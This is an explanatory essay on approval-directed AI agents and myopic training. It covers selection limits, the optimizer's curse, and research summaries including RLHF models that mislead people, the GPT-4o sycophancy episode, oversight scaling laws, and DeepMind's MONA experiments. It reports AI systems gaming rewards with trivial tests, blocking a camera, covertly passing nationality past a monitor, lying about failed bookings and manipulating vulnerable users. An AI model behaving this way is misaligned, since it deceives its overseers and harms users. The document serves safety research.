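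To keep the total factor at 10, the agent has to be less selective at each step when there are more steps. Over T steps, the factor is (1/q)ᵀ, so q has to be 10^(−1/T).

| Number of steps | Largest total factor if q = 0.1 at each step | q that keeps the total factor at 10 | Actions ruled out at each step with that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.794 | 21% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.977 | 2.3% |
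| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.998 | 0.23% |

With a hundred steps, Arthur can avoid only the worst-rated 2.3% of ordinary actions, which moves its average action from the 50th percentile of Hugh's ratings to the 51st. This is almost no selection, but it can still help on errands that fail because of rare, obvious blunders. If 1% of a person's steps would ruin the errand, the person completes 100 steps without a blunder only 37% of the time, while an agent that reliably rules out those steps always does. Beyond that, the selection doesn't help with errands that require unusually good ideas.

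The factors in the table are worst cases that apply only when the harm depends on a combination of steps. If each step instead carries its own separate risk and doesn't affect the situations that follow, the expected total harm grows by at most a factor of 10 with q = 0.1, however many steps there are. Selecting a little at each step is most dangerous when the steps work together, which is also when it makes Arthur most useful.

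Arthur could avoid the multiplication by selecting only once. It would draw complete 100-step plans from the reference distribution, including what to do if something unexpected happens, and pick one at random from the top tenth. The total factor is then 10, or 3.3 bits of selection. But Hugh now has to rate whole plans, so Arthur no longer has the short reach that was meant to separate it from an outcome-directed agent.

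### Milder versions of the approval rule

The most direct change is to have Arthur quantilize over Hugh's ratings, with a person's usual actions as the reference. The total selection is then at most log₂(1/q) bits times the number of steps. This also limits originality. If a person would think of the decisive step in an invention once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000. Arbital notes a similar problem with long-term results, where a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a good future if that future is very unlikely by default.

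Arthur could instead draw ordinary actions one at a time until one of them reaches a fixed rating, such as 0.8. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat" and show that it takes log₂(1/w) bits of selection, where w is the share of ordinary actions that pass. That is 1 bit if half of them pass and about 10 bits if one in a thousand does. Arthur narrows its behavior only where ordinary behavior isn't good enough. Because people's own habits determine how often each candidate comes up, Arthur is also safer than the satisficers described earlier, which accept whatever plan they happen to consider first. However, Arthur will often settle for an adequate step when a much better one was available.

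A threshold alone doesn't limit total selection, because w can be tiny when a step is difficult. But Beirami and colleagues give a convenient way to track the total. If Arthur accepts the Mth action it draws, it adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) nats to the count, which on average exactly equals the amount of selection in that step. For example, an action accepted on the fourth draw adds 1.83 nats. Arthur could keep a running total and return the errand to Hugh when the total reached a limit. Easy errands would rarely reach the limit, and Hugh would have to handle the hard ones.

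Aspiration-based designs give an agent a target for its expected score instead of telling it to maximize that score. If one action has an expected score of 0.6, another has 1.0 and the target is 0.8, the agent can toss a coin to choose between them. After each step, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps. The target covers the whole task, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the agent gives up any expected score above it.

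However, a target that limits the score does not limit the selection. Very different courses of action can have the same expected score, and some may be drastic, so the designers need additional safety criteria for choosing among them. Targets are also hard to combine with approval. Hugh's ratings already take the future into account, so a target for their total would count the same results repeatedly. A target for one final rating would avoid this, but it would make Arthur aim at an outcome.

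Christiano's own alternative removes the rating. He thought that approval-direction suited weak agents, which are unlikely to fool their user, and that imitation suited agents strong enough to copy a person convincingly. Real systems may be good at manipulation and still bad at imitation. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* presents his compromise, a game with a third player, an AI evaluator called Eva:

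1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanation.
2. Eva guesses which attempt is Hugh's.
3. Arthur tries to make Eva guess wrong.
4. Hugh has to complete the task properly, but he also tries to do it in a way that Eva would mistake for Arthur's.

Christiano argues that Arthur tries only to pass for Hugh, not to bring about anything in the world, so all the optimization in the result comes from Hugh's decisions about how to do the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva would conclude from a catastrophic action that the attempt was Arthur's, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. If Eva judges whole attempts, she can also notice small oddities that add up over many steps.

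The drawback is that Arthur can learn only what both of them can do in the same way. In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so the method can't teach Arthur to move at all. Christiano therefore expected to need a series of agents, each helping to train a more capable one. Such a series can undo a limit on selection, because if each agent stays within a factor of 10 of the one before it, the tenth may differ from the original person by a factor of 10¹⁰.

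### When the reference is a learned imitation

All limits based on a reference distribution assume that the reference is safe. Developers don't have a person's true probabilities for every action, so they use a model trained to predict what people do. When they train a language model on rewards, they commonly add a penalty for diverging from such a model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not constrain an advanced agent.

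A careful predictor can't rule out an action just because it has never seen a person take it. Suppose Hugh would never alter his own rating form, but the predictor gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that matched the predictor exactly would alter the form once in 1,000 times, even though Hugh never would. A 0.1-quantilizer could alter it once in 100 times without breaking its guarantee.

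The problem is worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event happens and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If the event has never happened, no past data count against this hypothesis. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary hypothesis, the predictor gives it at least about a millionth as much weight. The agent can then use about 20 bits of selection once, when the event happens, and maximize reward from then on with almost no further selection. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening.

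No real system is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Another copy of Mixtral wrote the student's part. The agent's total divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

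A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. Another language model rated the untrained model's transcripts above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as common for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat one. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence, because an average per token can hide a change like this.

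The teacher's silence was harmless and did not require the agent to find a clever plan. But the experiment shows that a small total budget can be enough to change an agent's behavior for the rest of an episode. That weakens any approval-based design in which Arthur chooses among actions proposed by a model of people.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models put an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to build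 a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also accept that this kind of limit could hinder superhuman performance.

Separate, later work on language models shows how hard it is to keep such a limit tight. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the penalty for leaving the original model must be weak for training to improve the model substantially. Such a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the probability of the best responses has collapsed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the ratings cautious instead of limiting the selection. With these ratings, removing the penalty raised the model's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8% and its divergence from the original model from 11.6 to 114. An agent trained this way is no longer mild, and its safety depends on the ratings being right about the unusual actions it finds.

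## How choosing the top-rated action exploits the overseer's mistakes

Hugh can rate Arthur's options accurately on average and still overrate the one Arthur picks. Suppose Arthur has written ten emails to a body shop, all equally good, and Hugh's rating of each is off by a random amount. Arthur sends the email with the highest rating, which is the one Hugh overrated most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even if Hugh has no bias and Arthur isn't trying to fool him.

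The more candidate actions Arthur compares, the larger the error in the top rating tends to be. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest of 10 errors averages about 1.5σ, the largest of 100 about 2.5σ, and the largest of a million about 4.9σ.

If the candidates also differ in quality, the winner is usually both better and luckier than the others. Write an action's rating as v + e, where v is its true value and e is Hugh's error. If v and e vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations τ and σ, the average share of the winner's lead that comes from error is

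σ² / (σ² + τ²)

When true values are as spread out as the errors, half of the lead is error. If Hugh's errors are half as large as that, the share falls to a fifth. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner's average lead over a typical action is as follows:

| Candidates | Lead in rating | Lead in true value | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
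| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Here, considering more candidates still gets Hugh a better email, though not one as good as its rating suggests. Discounting the ratings wouldn't change Arthur's choice either, because halving the gaps between ratings leaves the same action on top. Discounting makes a difference only if Hugh knows that he judges some kinds of action less accurately than others. Suppose he rates a familiar action 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange one 3, with a typical error of 2. If true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimates are 1.6 for the familiar action and 0.6 for the strange one.

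The result is much worse if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one action in 100,000 has wording that misleads Hugh and adds 10 to its rating. With 100 candidates per choice, Arthur finds such an action about once in 1,000 choices. With a million candidates, he finds about ten and almost certainly chooses one of them. The average true value of his choice falls from 3.44 to about 1.1, and it falls further if the misleading actions tend to be harmful. Whether more search helps therefore depends on Hugh's rarest errors, which he has had the least chance to notice.

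On a long errand, choosing the top-rated step also stops Hugh's errors from canceling out. If Arthur took 100 steps without regard to the ratings, the overrated steps would roughly balance the underrated ones, and the total error would usually be within 20σ of zero. When he takes the best of ten at every step, most of the errors are overratings, and they add up to about 109σ. In the table's example, Hugh would think the errand was going twice as well as it was.

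### Errors that favor agreement

People's errors are often not random. Many raters prefer an answer that agrees with them, and language models trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, which means that they endorse a user's false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when choosing the top-rated response makes this worse. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, and let u be the share of ordinary responses with ratings no higher than this one's. Picking the best of N responses then changes the frequency of agreement by

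N × Cov(g, uᴺ⁻¹)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing responses tend to have the larger values of uᴺ⁻¹. As N grows, only the responses at the very top of the ratings matter. Selection doesn't create a preference for agreement, but it amplifies whatever preference the top ratings contain.

This can make a small test misleading. Suppose 10% of Arthur's draft replies flatter Hugh. Most of the flattery is clumsy and fills the bottom 9% of the ratings, but some is skillful and fills the top 1%. If Arthur sends the better of two drafts, only 2.8% of the replies it sends are flattering. With ten drafts, the proportion is back to nearly 10%, and with a hundred it is 63%. A developer who tested only pairs of drafts would conclude that Hugh's ratings discourage flattery.

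Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of N responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others as N grew.

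Each question was a separate test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one flattering answer leads to the next. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the responses, because a rater who shares the mistake will prefer a response that repeats it. This applies to Hugh, who gives Arthur its errands and rates its steps.

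### Does the agent go looking for mistakes?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent like Arthur would actively search for its overseer's mistakes. He imagined a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Turner calls the first child "value-child" and the second "evaluation-child". They behave alike as long as the only way to impress her is to study. But evaluation-child also gains from anything that would fool her, and he finds more ways to fool her as he comes to understand her better.

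Turner concluded that designers should not motivate an agent with the output of a grader, meaning any procedure or person that scores its plans. Such an agent is motivated by a high score whether or not the score is accurate, so it uses its intelligence to find plans that the grader overrates. Making the grader hypothetical doesn't help. Turner's example is the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with that rating, but some plans would still have misled him. The precautions that stop Arthur from altering Hugh's rating form therefore don't solve this problem.

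Value-child can make mistakes too. In one reader's example, value-child reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain so that he will be less distracted in class. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he thinks value-child comes across such plans by accident, while evaluation-child has a reason to look for bad plans that look good.

Rohin Shah doubted that this made one design safer. He argued that both children choose plans by consulting some internal prediction, and both are safe only if something in the process notices that a plan is a trick. Turner answered that training would also affect which plans each child thought of. An agent rewarded for high grades would think of plans like studying how the grader works. Shah replied that the argument then depended on how training went, which Turner hadn't described. Training might equally produce a child who values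 challenging work and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Turner admitted that he still could not define exactly which agents he was warning about.

The missing definition matters less for Arthur, because Arthur is designed to take the action with the highest expected rating. It is still unclear where Arthur's candidate actions come from. If they are things an ordinary person might do, Arthur considers misleading actions only as often as people happen to think of them. But if Arthur composes candidates by working out what would raise Hugh's rating, it can find misleading actions directly.

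Training on ratings doesn't necessarily produce an agent that cares about ratings, as Turner stressed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether it does. A model that aims to please its grader normally behaves the same as one that aims to do the task, because the grader rewards doing the task. To separate the two, the researchers trained models on invented documents to make them believe that the grader preferred one thing and that users or developers preferred another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. These versions often followed the grader's preference, and the tendency grew during the run. The researchers also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The average shift toward the grader's preference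 was 33% for the original and 86% for the copy.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can move a model toward evaluation-child, but not that it always does or that safety training would fail to reverse it. It measured which side a model took, not how good the model was at inventing ways to fool a grader.

Turner conceded that approval-directed agents search over actions, and that there are far fewer actions than plans. With ten options at each step, Arthur compares ten actions, while an agent that plans 100 steps ahead has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from. Turner expected few problems of this kind when the set of actions is small, but he thought that even a three-paragraph description was a rich enough action to allow serious traps. If a writer has just ten reasonable choices for each of 200 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible texts. Christiano admitted the same danger on Arbital when he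 said that merely viewing an optimized action could distort a person's judgment.

Turner guessed that there was about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent as capable as the grader, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. So he didn't expect a better overseer to solve the problem.

### Models trained on people's ratings

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. The researchers trained the models with automatic scores meant to stand in for human judgment, then had people judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each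 answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
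| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they had not become lazier.

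Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage. Neither model usually had enough information to determine which answer was right, so training could reward little except sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

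Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, the one based on general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, although the training score no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests with people.

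The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about what happens when an overseer lacks the information needed to judge. The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, and in the repaired version, where the scorer had the passage, the model learned to answer correctly. This fits Christiano's condition that Hugh must know what Arthur knows. In both versions each answer was scored on its own, so they don't show whether Hugh would catch a mistake that later steps depended on.

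Users are easier to exploit than hired raters, because a model can learn about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

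In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to recognize those users from their background and encouraged their habits, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Arthur has only one overseer, Hugh, but Hugh's judgment may vary over time as it varied between users in the study. If Hugh rates carelessly when he is in a hurry, the top-rated action may then be one he would normally reject. Arthur would choose that action just by predicting Hugh's rating correctly, without planning or waiting for him to be in a hurry.

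These conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for long tasks improved. The result therefore doesn't establish whether longer chains of steps increase harm.

A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but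 OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it liked it. It finished the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

This shows that the problem occurs outside simulations, and that people can prefer a model their own supervisors would reject. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI approved the changes but disliked the result, much as Hugh might approve each of Arthur's steps and dislike where they lead.

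The case also bears on long conversations. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the statement in *30th April 2025* (2025). A user may like each supportive reply and still be worse off after a month of them. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't publish measurements of the effect, so the statement doesn't show how fast such harm builds up.

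### Can a stronger overseer keep up?

Christiano's main answer to the problem of a weak overseer is amplification. Hugh uses many copies of the current Arthur as assistants. They divide a difficult question into parts, look up facts and check one another's work, and Hugh combines their answers into a rating. Engineers use these ratings to train a more capable Arthur, whose copies then help Hugh train the next one. This avoids the weak-overseer problem if Hugh and his assistants are always better judges than the agent in training.

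This works only if the assistants are honest and the team is better at catching tricks than the next agent is at finding them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the second condition depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one it loses. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability.

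| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is hardly better than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model, then uses that model to check a stronger one, and so on up to the final opponent.

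The formula that Engels and colleagues use shows when bootstrapping helps. Suppose the opponent is 500 points more capable than the overseer, but the game favors overseers enough to make the two evenly matched. Checking the opponent directly then works half the time. With one model in between, each of the two checks works 81% of the time, so both work 65% of the time. The chance that every check works is 66% with two models in between and 65% with three, because each added model makes the checks easier but adds another check that could fail. If the game doesn't favor overseers, so that equally capable players are evenly matched, the same 500-point gap means a direct check works about 5% of the time and two checks both work about 4% of the time.

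Amplification therefore needs a task on which judging is easier than deceiving. Results are mixed on how common such tasks are. As general ability rose, overseers improved faster than their opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but more slowly in Backdoor Code. The stronger opponents in Backdoor Code were just more likely to produce a working program, though, and were no better at hiding their flaws.

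The estimates test Christiano's proposal only indirectly. No people took part, and the overseer was usually a single model, without the many copies and extra time that amplification would give it. The opponents were also told to win by deception, whereas Arthur misleads Hugh only when a misleading action is rated higher than every honest one. That makes the figures too pessimistic for ordinary errands, such as choosing a body shop, but more relevant when an action mainly affects Hugh's opinion of it.

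On a long task, even a good overseer has many chances to fail. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure is enough to lose control for good, the chance of staying in control shrinks exponentially with the number of checks. An overseer who misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions has about a 50% chance of missing at least one of the first 69. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but if Hugh's assistants all have the same blind spot, a trick that works once will keep working.

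### Visible reasoning, small actions and short lists

Hugh might do better if Arthur had to explain each proposal. He can learn something new from an explanation, such as a forecast that the shop will close on Friday. But if Hugh's rating depends on the explanation, Arthur will choose the explanation that gets the highest rating. Wen and colleagues' models gave arguments with their answers, and those arguments misled people.

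Keeping the reasoning out of the ratings may not be enough either. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private space to think, which they had not used in training. There the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning sometimes showed that the model intended to manipulate people, so reading it could have given some warning. But the reasoning was not an independent check on the advice, because training had distorted both.

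Restricting Arthur to small actions is more promising. When Arthur chooses which of six body shops to phone, none of the options contains much that could mislead Hugh. But people also want agents to write reports, programs and emails. Engineers could have Arthur write an email one word at a time, with a rating for each word, but Hugh would have the same trouble as with Ngo's novel, because he could judge a word only by forecasting the rest of the email. Small actions help most on tasks where Hugh can judge each action without imagining a long continuation.

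Arthur could also consider fewer candidates. With ten per step instead of a million, the error in the winner's rating shrinks from 4.9σ to 1.5σ. If one candidate in 100,000 is misleading, Arthur will come across one only about once in every 100 errands of 100 steps.

This calculation assumes that misleading candidates stay rare, but training on Hugh's ratings can make them common. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that almost always behaved well. It sampled responses as usual, without being told to search for tricks, and training made the approved ones more likely. Within a few rounds, harmful responses had become normal. An agent trained this way can exploit its overseer even if it considers only one option, because the search happened during training. A short list protects Hugh only if the options come from a source his ratings haven't shaped, such as a record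 of what people ordinarily do.

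## Experiments with agents trained one step at a time on an overseer's forecast

Training on approval can teach an agent to exploit its overseer, so researchers have looked for training methods that give it less reason to. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim. In the comments on their post about *MONA*, one of them recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his writing.

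The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score for unwanted behavior through at least two steps that only work together. It doesn't address single-step reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it progress because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to notice and less harmful. An agent has less opportunity to undermine its own evaluation with a single action, and it can't first lead the overseer into a situation no human has seen before.

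### What the training maximizes

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V is the total of all later rewards. MONA removes V and puts a forecast in its place:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Together they correspond to Hugh's rating, M(s, a). Arthur predicts that rating each time it chooses an action, whereas a MONA agent learns during training which actions earn high ratings. To train a MONA agent, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard learning algorithm on these.

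Suppose phoning a certain body shop would later make Hugh's ratings more generous, through a chain of events he doesn't foresee. Ordinary training would reinforce the phone call, because the generous ratings count toward every step that led to them. MONA would reinforce the call based only on Hugh's rating of the call itself.

Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. The agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something the training maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all later situations and rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the present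 situation and its two present scores.

The agent can still gain by making Hugh wrongly expect a good result, since that raises its present score. The theorem also assumes that later events don't affect the present approval. If Hugh waits to see what happens before he rates a step, that assumption fails and the agent again has a reason to influence what happens next.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that approval can make up for the short horizon. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If it equals the reward that the best possible policy would collect, the agent performs as well as that policy. This is closely related to Ngo's argument that ratings of steps can contain a goal, and both have the same problem. If the reward is flawed and the best way to maximize it is to cheat, an agent trained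 on a perfect forecast of that reward will learn to cheat one step at a time. Hugh has to forecast whether a step will lead to something he wants, which may not be the same as a high score.

### Three tests

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback, and the difference was that only ordinary reinforcement learning counted later rewards toward earlier actions.

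In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve a programming problem. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of those tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

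With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

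MONA gave the model no reason to write trivial tests, but also no reason to vary them, since ten copies of one correct test could score as well as ten different tests. The variety presumably came from the model's existing habits, so the result shows that training one step at a time can leave good habits intact, but is weaker evidence about whether it can create them.

The second task involved invented loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

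The ordinarily trained model scored well above this limit, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to pass on the nationality indirectly through its summaries. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary model then did much worse, while the MONA model did about as well as before. The MONA model scored close to the most it could without using nationality.

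The monitor did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still passed it on covertly. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Removing the monitor would therefore not necessarily have given the overseer an honest summary.

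The third task used a grid of 16 squares. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. For example, the intended solution would earn 0.94 if it took 6 steps, while the cheat would earn 1.80 even if it took 20.

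The researchers calculated approval from a policy that pushes in one box, as intended, so moving a box in front of the camera earned little approval. The MONA agent learned the intended solution, while an agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. In another experiment, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated. MONA training stopped the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping an agent from discovering the cheat.

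These experiments test the mechanism well because they change the horizon and keep the feedback fixed. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. Models, fixed rules or known answers also supplied the feedback instead of people. The researchers had looked for tasks in which cheating over several steps earns more reward. They tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled into it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

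A reader of their post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to cheat on. One of the researchers agreed that this would be useful but said the core team had moved on to other work.

### Looking a few steps ahead

MONA can also allow a little planning. In "M-step" myopia, the agent maximizes its rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of the state it ends up in. Later rewards don't count at all, whereas a discount factor would only shrink them gradually.

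Farquhar and colleagues tried different horizons on the grid. Longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it usually solved the task without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than with very inaccurate approval.

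The safe range of horizons depends on how hard it is to cheat. In a version of the grid with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without cheating. In a real task, the overseer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

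A shorter horizon is not always safer, though. An agent might take the first step of a cheat because that step looks good on its own, and then be able to complete the rest. The researchers also built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They could not prove that a given horizon rules out a given kind of cheating.

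The size of a step matters for the same reason. If Arthur can write and send a whole contract as one action, a trick inside the contract is a single-step hack, and MONA offers no protection. The first task allowed such a hack, because the model could write a program that recognized each of its own tests and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Some models did this, but the length penalty outweighed the reward they gained. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, and admit that this could severely restrict a highly capable agent.

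### Six ways to produce approval

MONA's protection depends on approval coming from a forecast, but overseers can forecast in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of an action if it would help them.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
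3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task themselves, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and bases approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer bases approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards it earned.

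The first method limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. The second lets the agent do things the overseer could not, as long as the overseer can see why they help. Farquhar and colleagues used the second method for the loan and programming tasks and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The sixth method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third has a less obvious problem. A trader in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary secretly conveys nationality, and correctly bet that the agent will earn a high reward. The overseer sees only the market's forecast of success, so they approve of the summary. Hugh would run the same risk if he asked a panel of experts whether Arthur's step would lead to a high rating, because an expert could correctly say yes without mentioning that the rating would be undeserved.

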